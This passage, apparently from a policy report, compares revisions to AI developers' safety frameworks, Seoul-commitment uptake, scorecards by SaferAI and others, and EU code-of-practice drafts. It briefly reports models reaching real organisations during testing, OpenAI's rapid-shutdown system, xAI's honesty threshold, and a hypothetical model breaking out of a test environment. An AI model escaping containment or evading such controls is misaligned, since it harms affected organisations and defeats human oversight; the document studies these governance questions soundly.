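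The rules cover three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. OpenAI must review a model before moving it from one stage to the next. This fills a gap in version 2, which focused on the decision to deploy. Version 2 required security controls during development at the High level, but generally required other safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The July breach happened during testing, before any decision about release.

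OpenAI also built a central system for stopping its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including training and evaluation, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models' output stops too. This is safer than leaving models running unsupervised after a failure, but the 35 seconds begin only once a person or system has noticed the problem and decided to act.

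Safety cases are at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally as strong as the safety cases in other dangerous industries. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to meet for AI, because each new level of ability brings new complications. A developer that meant to avoid the work could say the same, so the test will be whether OpenAI ever holds back a training run because its safety case is too weak.

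In practice, OpenAI's internal standard rose in steps between July and November, and the second lapse led to a stricter rule instead of an exception. This is the clearest example of a ratchet among the four companies. But it has lasted only a few months, and OpenAI has not yet had to maintain the rules through a long period without accidents.

The incidents mostly strengthened standards other than the ones competition had weakened. The competitor clause covers how far OpenAI may relax its safeguards when a rival is careless, while the new rules cover how it contains its own models during research. In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI neither withdrew the clause nor mentioned using it. A breach gives a company its own reasons to improve containment, because its models can damage its systems and reputation, but much less reason to promise strict limits on release while rivals promise nothing.

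OpenAI still sees competition as an obstacle. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a company post in which OpenAI argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, and said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It proposed that developers agree on limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Other companies have reason to be interested, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But the proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and what a company would have to show to pass it.

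The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, the month of the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says the team still exists. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI gave up the dedicated team it promised in 2023 just as its models were approaching the thresholds the team was meant to watch.

### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind has both tightened and loosened its framework. The company published the first version in 2024 and tightened its process for mitigating risks in version 2.0, in February 2025. Most of the loosening came in version 3.0, in September 2025, and version 3.1, in 2026, reversed a little of it.

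Version 3.0 removed more than the 2020–2024 baseline from the threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Zhu shows that it also dropped the mention of a doubling of the pace ("2x") and narrowed the threshold from any model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress substantially to one that "has been used" to do so. The "2x" was only an example, so the company did not give up a precise rule. Losing the word "can" may be more important, because a model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody had yet used to do so, would have met the old definition and does not meet the new one.

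An undefined baseline can also rise with the pace of progress. Suppose AI progress ran at a pace of 1 from 2020 to 2024, 1.5 the next year and 2 the year after. The latest pace is double the 2020–2024 baseline but only a third faster than the year before. Each annual comparison could look unremarkable while the total acceleration became very large. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions, which is hard to reconcile with leaving this baseline undefined. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much more specific. A model can reach it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, if that pace is sustained for several months.

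Version 3.0 also lets Google DeepMind consider a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose, when deciding whether to deploy it. Version 2.0 had no such provision. The new provision appears closer to the comparison that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes in every case than to OpenAI's formal competitor clause, an exception that the company must announce.

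Accountability became vaguer as well. Google DeepMind used to name three councils that would review risks and now refers to an "appropriate governance function". The same people may still review the risks, but an outsider can no longer tell who should have approved a decision, or notice if the company leaves out one of the councils.

Google DeepMind's version 3.1 strengthened security against insiders, which shows that a company can tighten its framework after loosening it. The company's own accounts were a poor guide to whether it was tightening or loosening its commitments. Across the last two revisions, it fully announced the changes to 11 of the 17 commitments it strengthened and to none of the 23 it loosened.

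### Meta's longer framework

Meta's 2026 framework is much longer than the one it replaced. The best-known change is to the stated response for models that reach Meta's "high" risk threshold, which went from "Do not release" in version 1.1 to "Deploy with mitigations" in version 2.

The full texts of the two versions differ less than their labels do. Under the old version, Meta also had to reduce the risk to a moderate level, which implies that Meta might eventually release the model. Under the new version, Meta may not deploy such a model externally unless it has strong evidence that its safeguards will withstand deliberate attacks and keep the risk at moderate or below. Zhu coded the change as both a strengthening and a weakening. Meta weakened the presumption against release but must now meet a more demanding standard of evidence.

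The change may also reflect a different way of releasing models. Meta made the weights of its Llama models available for download, and anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards away, so withholding the model was the only reliable protection. If Meta runs a model on its own servers, it can keep its classifiers in place, monitor users and withdraw access. That makes "deploy with mitigations" much easier to defend than it would be for a model whose weights anyone can download.

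Meta disclosed this change almost word for word in its list of revisions, but the list omitted 34 of the 81 material changes. Each new commitment gives outsiders something to hold the company to, but also makes the framework longer and the next revision harder to follow.

### xAI's unexplained revisions

xAI published two drafts of its framework in February 2025, then new versions in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. It gave no account of any of these revisions. In August, it replaced a promise that outsiders would attack its safeguards to find weaknesses, and the new text asks less of third parties. A company may have good reasons for such a change, such as a strong internal team, but xAI did not offer any.

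The clearest loss was xAI's numerical threshold for honesty. In December 2025, xAI's criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark, and it planned to add similar thresholds based on other benchmarks. MASK tests whether a model will state something it otherwise treats as false when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. In June 2026, xAI instead described a general process for deciding whether each risk is acceptable, with some margin for safety.

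xAI's old threshold was so lax that a model could answer dishonestly in 49 of 100 cases and still pass. A new model could be several times less honest than the last one without breaching the framework. A threshold like this gives a developer no reason to improve once its models are below it, so it limits effort from the start. But MASK is a public benchmark, so an outsider could run it and show that xAI had failed. The new process covers every risk that xAI identifies and could be stricter in practice, but nobody outside the company can check whether a model has passed.

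The new wording uses the vocabulary of the EU code of practice, including "systemic risk" and criteria for accepting it, so xAI may have been adapting its framework to regulation when it removed the number. But if Zhu's search was complete, xAI gave no explanation for the 44 material changes in its June revision, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to justify changes under California's SB 53.

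### How the competitor clause spread

Three of the leading developers have written competitors into their frameworks, in this order:

- October 2024: Anthropic adds a footnote to version 2.0 of its scaling policy. It might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, but would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.
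- February 2025: Google DeepMind writes in version 2.0 that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.
- April 2025: OpenAI adds its clause on rivals that lack comparable safeguards.
- September 2025: Google DeepMind allows marginal risk to influence individual deployment decisions.
- February 2026: Anthropic publishes its appendix on competitors when it gives up its unilateral promise to pause.

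The changes that Zhu quotes from Meta and xAI include no similar clause, although both companies face the same competition.

OpenAI probably copied some of its clause from Anthropic's footnote. OpenAI's version 2 cites Meta's framework as a source for its criteria on which dangers to track, and Anthropic's updated policy as the parallel for its new reports. OpenAI's staff had therefore presumably read the Anthropic policy that contained the footnote. The two clauses are also similar in structure. Both take effect when a rival crosses a threshold without matching safeguards, and both require the company to admit something in public. OpenAI left out Anthropic's promise to lobby for regulation and added the condition that it must stay more careful than the rival.

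Shared pressure must also explain some of the pattern. Google DeepMind's two provisions differ from the others in wording and in how they work, as one would expect if the companies had the same worry but drafted their own answers. In version 2, OpenAI mentions the growing number of companies building frontier models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a powerful, freely downloadable model in January 2025, shortly before Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their texts, but this release cannot have started the trend because Anthropic's footnote is older.

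Most likely, competition made the companies want an exception, and at least one of them modeled its version on Anthropic's text. Coincidence is the least plausible explanation, because these companies follow one another's frameworks closely. Anthropic had hoped that its rivals would copy its safeguards. OpenAI did copy the idea of a safeguards report, and it probably took the exception from the same document.

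The changes at the four companies compare as follows.

| Developer | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reports on safeguards; in practice, isolation, monitoring and rapid shutdown of research models | Persuasion dropped; nuclear risks and most of model autonomy downgraded; outside access made discretionary; competitor clause added |
| Google DeepMind | Mitigation process in version 2.0; security against insiders in version 3.1 | AI research threshold; duty to update safety cases; named councils; marginal risk allowed to influence deployment |
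| Meta | Many new commitments; evidence that safeguards withstand attack | Presumption against releasing a high-risk model |
| xAI | Acceptance criteria for every identified risk | Outside testing of safeguards; numerical threshold for honesty |

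## Uptake of the Seoul commitments and outside scorecards

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each wrote a safety framework they could later revise, but eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments apparently never published one, although the agreement required it. Of the 12 that did, eight scored 20% or less when outside researchers compared their frameworks with risk management in other dangerous industries.

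### What the signatories promised

The Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, has eight numbered commitments. Five are about managing risk. Each company promised to assess its models' risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It would also describe how it planned to stay below the thresholds and what it would do if a model exceeded them, and keep investing in its ability to do all this. Under the other three commitments, it would assign people and resources to the work, report publicly on its progress and explain what part outsiders play. Each company was to publish its framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

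Companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model depends on those thresholds, so each company decides how strict it is. For example, according to Stelling and colleagues, the threshold in Meta's earlier framework applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a rival's model could enable the same scenario, Meta's promise to stop would no longer apply, even if the framework's wording had not changed.

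The text limits this freedom in one way, by saying that outsiders or the company itself should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Most frameworks do badly on this. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, because those frameworks relied on undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". A threshold can be testable without a number, but its terms need to be defined.

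### Who published a framework

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The UK government added more signatories to its list on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
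| Did not publish one | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

Stelling and colleagues name six of the eight companies that have not published a framework. They don't mention IBM or Samsung, but the twelve published frameworks they count include none from either company.

The first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* noted in August 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before they signed, so the deadline required nothing new of them. Naver also had a framework in 2024. Stelling and colleagues count all twelve companies as having kept the promise to publish. That is generous to xAI, which had only a draft by the Paris summit and released the final version in August 2025, six months late. That July it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack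 tests, and the final version no longer contained those thresholds.

Companies that published nothing have faced no penalty under the agreement. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral may have written an unpublished one, since it signed the EU code of practice, which requires companies to give the AI Office a framework. Z.ai has taken no public position on the code.

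The agreement probably raised the minimum in one respect. Three signatories had detailed frameworks when they signed, and twelve have them now. Some of the other nine might have published anyway, but a common deadline plausibly explains why so many did so in such a short time. The count then stopped at twelve, the number METR found in 2025 and Stelling and colleagues still gave in a version of their study finished after February 2026.

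### How much of the promise to stop remains

The Seoul text requires companies to set out processes for continuing development only if the remaining risk stays below their thresholds, so a framework without a promise to stop falls short of it. Only eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's 2025 survey had conditions for halting development, so at most eight of the 20 signatories had a written framework that included them.

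Stelling and colleagues also graded how firm these promises were. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI received the highest score, 50%, although xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in certain cases. The other eight companies scored 25% or less.

These scores are already out of date for some of the leading developers. The promise survives to different degrees in their current texts:

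- OpenAI still promises to halt development of a model at its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, though its competitor clause could lower what counts as adequate.
- Meta still makes the external release of a high-risk model conditional on strong evidence that its safeguards work. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute nevertheless thought it had backslid on pausing.
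- Anthropic promises to delay only under certain conditions about its rivals.
- Google DeepMind has "effectively voided" its earlier pause commitments, in the Institute's account of one reviewer's judgement.
- xAI has a general process for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

Among the smaller developers, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have each published only one labelled version of their safety framework, so their original commitments are unchanged. Those commitments were weak, and these companies are also less likely than larger developers to build the first model that would test them.

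A company that deletes the promise from its framework has not withdrawn from the Seoul agreement, where it made the same promise. But the agreement sets no thresholds, so unless the company's framework sets a clear one, nobody can say when the Seoul promise applies.

### The Paris and New Delhi summits

Governments could have filled this gap. At Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, including when a model's abilities would be too dangerous without safeguards (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 2024). These would have raised the minimum considerably, because a company could no longer have met its obligations by choosing a lax threshold.

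There is little sign that this happened. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers at Paris emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, which it thought put the future of the Seoul goals in doubt. The frameworks also show almost no outside influence on how much risk is tolerable. Stelling and colleagues gave nearly every company zero for seeking outside guidance on this. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 10% for referring to relevant research and industry forums.

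The evidence on the New Delhi summit of February 2026 is more indirect. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its latest index until June 2026 and still checked companies against the 2024 Seoul text. None of the index's 37 indicators is a company commitment from Paris or New Delhi. If either summit had produced a stricter promise about catastrophic risk, an index of this kind would probably include it.

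### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They took their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the practice, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if its description is exemplary. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them and setting limits, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process.

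| Dimension | Median company | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best of the twelve on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues infer that low scores may result more from companies' choices than from limits on what is feasible. The case is strongest for governance, where companies could borrow risk committees and internal audits from banking or nuclear power. Risk analysis may require methods that nobody has invented yet, which would explain why even the combined score is so low.

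The 54% is a poor measure of how far ahead the leaders are. If twelve companies each scored 0% or 50% on every criterion by coin toss, every company would average about 25% and none would be meaningfully better than another. Yet their combined score would be almost 50%, because the chance that all twelve score zero on the same criterion is only 1 in 4,096. Some of the gap between 18% and 54% will come from such chance variation, including grading errors. A better measure of dispersion is the gap between the best company, Anthropic, and the median, which is 16 percentage points. Anthropic would gain 20 points by copying the others.

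The best practices are spread widely across companies. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its management risk committee, while nine of the other eleven companies scored zero. Amazon scored highest on measures to protect model weights. Naver tied with OpenAI for board oversight. Cohere came last overall but had the clearest process for deciding which risks to address first. Companies outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

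There is little sign that these practices are spreading, as they should be if standards were ratcheting up. Many good ideas appear in only one framework, and at least one has disappeared. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a dedicated programme for finding new categories of risk, but nine of the twelve companies now score zero on this, and none scores above 10%. The smaller companies may have scored well because, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, it is easier to publish an ambitious promise if nobody expects you to have to carry it out soon. G42's third place overall also deserves some caution, because SaferAI helped to write the company's framework.

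Six companies have overall scores bunched in the middle, between 16% and 21%, but companies with similar totals often do quite different things. Microsoft scored 18% overall, with 28% for risk treatment and 7% for risk identification. xAI scored 16% overall, with 5% for risk treatment and 22% for risk identification. If the companies had all done roughly what Seoul required and stopped, their scores in each category should be more alike.

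The evidence of a common minimum is better on individual criteria. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for having a procedure to decide whether to develop or deploy a model, which the Seoul text explicitly requires. On practices the text does not mention, scores often cluster at zero. For example, no company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. This looks like a ceiling, but many companies also neglect things they did promise, such as testable thresholds.

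The study grades only what the frameworks contain, so it can miss good practice and reward promises that companies don't keep. xAI received credit for promising to publish its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. A company can also score well for defining thresholds even if they are far too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores are low partly because the study deliberately set a demanding standard, listing practices that other industries took decades to develop. The differences between companies are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

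### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, including current harms, governance and information sharing. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and each could decide how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

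| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Between the third and fourth editions, one company's grade rose, three stayed the same and four fell. Three of the four that fell (Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek) already had a D, so the gap between the leaders and most of the rest appears to have widened. The fourth, OpenAI, missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the Institute's text lists it as a C+ in one place.

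Changes in the index may explain some of the decline. The Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. For the first time, xAI also did not return the company survey, so the reviewers had less evidence in its favour. Its F for current harms had more to do with Grok generating sexual images, including of minors, than with anything the Seoul text covers.

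The domain for safety frameworks is closer to the subject of the agreement. The five companies with a published framework received grades from B− down to D, and the four without one received D− or F. Every company with a published framework therefore outscored every company without one, but the gap between the best and worst publishers was much wider than the gap between the worst publisher and the best non-publisher. Signing without publishing did little for a company's grade. Mistral, a signatory, finished below both DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which never signed.

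The index also records practices that go beyond the Seoul text, where real dispersion above the minimum should appear. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Together with Google DeepMind, they are also the only companies of the nine to have filed a report under the G7's voluntary scheme, in which developers answer a long questionnaire about their safety practices. Meta, xAI and Mistral could have done so and did not. (The three Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country.)

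On other practices, the leaders do no better than the other developers. None of the nine ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. Almost none obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the Institute that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. The developers therefore differ mostly in their policies and disclosure, which are less burdensome than a long trial or a delay.

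The Institute's check on the Seoul commitments is weaker evidence, because the companies supplied some of it. The Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still doing so. A company can finish implementing an undemanding framework sooner than a demanding one, so being further along does not mean that its models are safer.

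### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades companies against what they promised, whereas the scorecards so far grade them against ideals. The study covers the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text. A company gets a point for each indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 show that it did what the phrase describes.

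The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the government had mostly written down what the leaders were already doing, and the scores suggest that most other companies had not caught up.

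Five companies have the same score, 37%, which looks like bunching at a low level of effort. The true level may be even lower, because at least 14 of the 16 companies satisfied seven of the indicators, sometimes without doing anything. For instance, a company that makes no images or audio automatically received full marks for labelling them. A company with 11 points may therefore have earned as few as four on indicators that distinguished it from the rest.

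Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but this cannot be right. With eleven companies at zero and none earning all three available points, the average could not exceed 21%.) A low score does not prove that a company's weights are easy to steal, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security and only one of the eight commitments required any public reporting. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have little to protect. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each showed two of the three practices without obvious harm to their security, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

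### Bunching, dispersion and where the minimum lies

The rankings depend partly on who grades them. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind's framework the better grade, even though the Institute used indicators developed by SaferAI. AI Lab Watch, a third scorecard that Stelling and colleagues cite, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the dates and the range of evidence. The rest comes from judgement. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the two graders initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, even though each was a simple yes or no.

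The size of the leaders' advantage is more consistent. The top company scored 1.9 times the median in Stelling and colleagues' study and 1.7 times in Wang and colleagues'. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the ratio is 3.0, or 2.0 without the two companies that did not sign at Seoul. These ratios are only roughly comparable because the scales measure different things, but all three sets of graders found a leading group well ahead of a typical company. Scores differ among large developers as well as between large and small ones. In Stelling and colleagues' study, the five leading developers' scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 16% for xAI.

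It is harder to tell how much of this spread lies above the Seoul minimum. Wang and colleagues' scale stops at 100%, where a company has done everything it promised, so it cannot measure anything a company does beyond that. The other two scales can measure effort above the minimum but do not mark where the minimum falls. A researcher could mark it on SaferAI's scale with fairly little work by grading the Seoul text against the 65 criteria, as if it were a company's framework. If the text scored about 18%, the six companies in the middle would be at the minimum. If it scored 30%, only Anthropic and OpenAI would be above it.

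Even without that test, the evidence does not fit well with a strict ceiling, which would require most companies to have reached the minimum. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories did not publish the document they had promised, and no company could show that it had kept all of its promises to the White House. Much of the variation is therefore among companies that have not yet done what they agreed to do.

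## How the EU code of practice changed between drafts

The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, whereas the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a common text. Three drafts were published before the final version, so we can see which safety duties grew and which shrank as companies and campaigners argued over them. The final safety chapter names fewer risks than the first draft and allows more exceptions, but its duties are more precise, and some go beyond what leading developers were doing.

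### A voluntary way to meet a binding duty

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm linked to the abilities of the most advanced models. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough to fall under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

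The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so the code supplies it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign have the same duties but must prove compliance another way.

Thirteen independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission's AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome. They published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline. Hundreds of people and organisations commented on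 each of the first two drafts.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) warned that measures might be added, removed or modified. Nobody had yet agreed to them, so a duty that disappeared between drafts is not an example of erosion. The drafts show what people bargained over, but to learn whether the code raised the minimum standard, we have to compare the final text with what companies were already doing.

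The table follows five provisions through the four texts.

| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment before release | "Sufficient" expert testing | Only if the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is similarly safe or no evaluator can be found | Fell, then partly recovered |
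| Risks every company must assess | Six | Five | Four | Four | Fell |
| Exemption for similar models | General principle | Can remove the need for outside assessment | Still an exemption | Exemption with a benchmark test | Moved: more powerful, but harder to qualify for |
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay", including near misses | Near misses only "encouraged" | "Without undue delay" | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Rose on speed, fell on near misses |
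| Framework assessment and updates | Assess every year | Assess every six months | Assess and update | Assess every year, or sooner if there is cause | Rose, then fell back |

### Outside assessment and the exemption for similar models

In the first draft, companies promised to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The draft did not define "sufficient", and it included a question for readers about when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

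The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was much narrower. A company needed outside assessors for a risk only if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own staff and explain why.

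The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made outside assessment the default again, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought companies would find it harder to exempt themselves than under the second draft. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) objected that they could still do so by citing their own expertise or assessments of "similarly safe" models. The draft strengthened the default but left wide exceptions.

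The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets a company skip outside evaluation of a risk if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. In-house expertise no longer exempts a company. The text gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. In March, Soder and Oueslati (2025) had argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that a failed four-week search should be the only ground for exemption. The final text is close to this proposal but keeps the exemption for similarly safe models.

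That exemption began as a general principle. Under the first draft, thorough measures were less necessary if a new model probably had the same abilities as models that companies had already "safely deployed". The second draft put the principle into practice by excusing a company from outside assessment if its model was similar to another model, but it defined similarity strictly. The two models had to match so closely in their design, training, abilities and safeguards that most AI safety researchers would expect them to have "a very similar risk profile".

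Even a strict test can let risk build up gradually if companies compare each model with the previous one. Suppose that each new model is 5% more capable than the last, and that researchers consider 5% negligible. After ten steps, the newest model is 63% more capable than the original, although no step was large enough to require an outside assessment. The final text makes this harder, because a new model qualifies for the exemption only if it scores no higher than a safe reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The exemption is more powerful than it was in November 2024, but fewer models should qualify for it.

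### Risks, incidents and updates

The first draft listed six risks that every company had to assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft made automated research part of a broader category, loss of human oversight. The third removed discrimination from the required list. Four risks remain in the final code: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described these four as non-negotiable.

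Although the list of risks shrank from six to four, only discrimination disappeared entirely. The definition of manipulation also narrowed. The first draft included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", while the second concentrated on harmful campaigns such as large-scale election interference.

The Act's definition of systemic risk can be used to argue for or against including discrimination. The risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can also discriminate. But the definition also covers harm to fundamental rights that can spread widely, and a bias in one general-purpose model can pass into many products built on it. Companies must still look for systemic risks beyond the four listed, so they could still identify discrimination as one, but they have more freedom to decide that it doesn't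 qualify.

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The first draft repeated this phrase and added a duty to report near misses. The second draft only encouraged companies to report near misses. The final code adds deadlines that depend on the harm (ALLAI, *GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). A company has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

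The deadlines are an improvement because a company can no longer decide for itself how much delay is "undue". The loss of near misses from the reporting rules also matters, because regulators could learn nearly as much from a near miss as from an accident. If a model breaks out of a test environment and staff stop it just before it damages anything, the company may have no duty to report it.

The rules on updating frameworks briefly became stricter. The first draft required companies to assess every year whether their framework was adequate and whether they were following it. The second draft changed this to every six months and required companies to improve their framework's effectiveness over time. The final text returned to a yearly assessment, or an earlier one if a company has reason to think its framework is no longer adequate. It also requires a changelog explaining how and why the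 framework changed.

Microsoft used the code to justify holding its own review discussions yearly instead of every six months. It could not have done this if the code had kept the six-month rule instead of returning to a yearly assessment.

### Whether existing practice set the limit

Some critics thought companies had weakened the code to match what they already did. The Ada Lovelace Institute found the third draft "considerably diluted" compared with the first, and thought it drew largely on companies' existing practices and their promises in international agreements. CAIDP, a digital policy group that took part in the drafting, warned that the requirements were moving further from the spirit of the Act.

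The second draft contains the best evidence for this claim, because its authors explained many of their changes and often reported who had objected:

- **Publication.** Companies complained that publishing a report on each model's risks was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The authors allowed them to redact some commercially sensitive information and to publish model cards instead.
- **Timing.** The first draft required companies to send these reports to the AI Office before the decisions they concerned. Companies feared that this would amount to asking for approval, so the authors made the reports due when a model went on the market.
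- **Internal documents.** Under the first draft, the AI Office would have seen the same report that the company used for its own decisions. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then restrict internal research on risks, and the authors dropped the requirement.
- **Outside assessment.** Some respondents wanted it to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted stricter rules than the first draft had. Companies argued that there were too few qualified assessors and that the rule could turn into a system of prior approval.

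The third draft removed all the numerical performance indicators. The second had suggested, for example, that large companies spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research, and that they spend at least 75% as much engineering time on drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities as on their largest project unrelated to safety. The drafters had called these figures preliminary. They said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead, and did not say that companies had made them drop the targets. A 10% target might have become a ceiling for companies that would have done more, but it would also have given outsiders a figure to check.

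Companies evidently won concessions on disclosure and probably on measurement. But the final code contains several things that the leading companies were not already doing, which suggests that their existing practice did not set the upper limit. It makes outside evaluation the default, although the Future of Life Institute found that truly independent reviews were still rare a year later. It also requires companies to assess harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework between the code's third draft and its final text.

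Security against insiders is another example. The third draft called for protection against well-resourced attackers below the level of a state, including insiders. Anthropic later excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard had to stop, but the final code still covers insider threats.

The Act's wording explains the pattern of changes better than existing practice does. The drafters wrote that the Act's provisions had principally guided them. The deadlines for reporting incidents survived, and they give a precise meaning to a phrase in the Act. The duties to report near misses and publish full reports had much less basis in the Act, and they shrank. The Act requires companies to test their models but does not clearly require outside testing, which Soder and Oueslati considered arguably the most contentious issue in the process.

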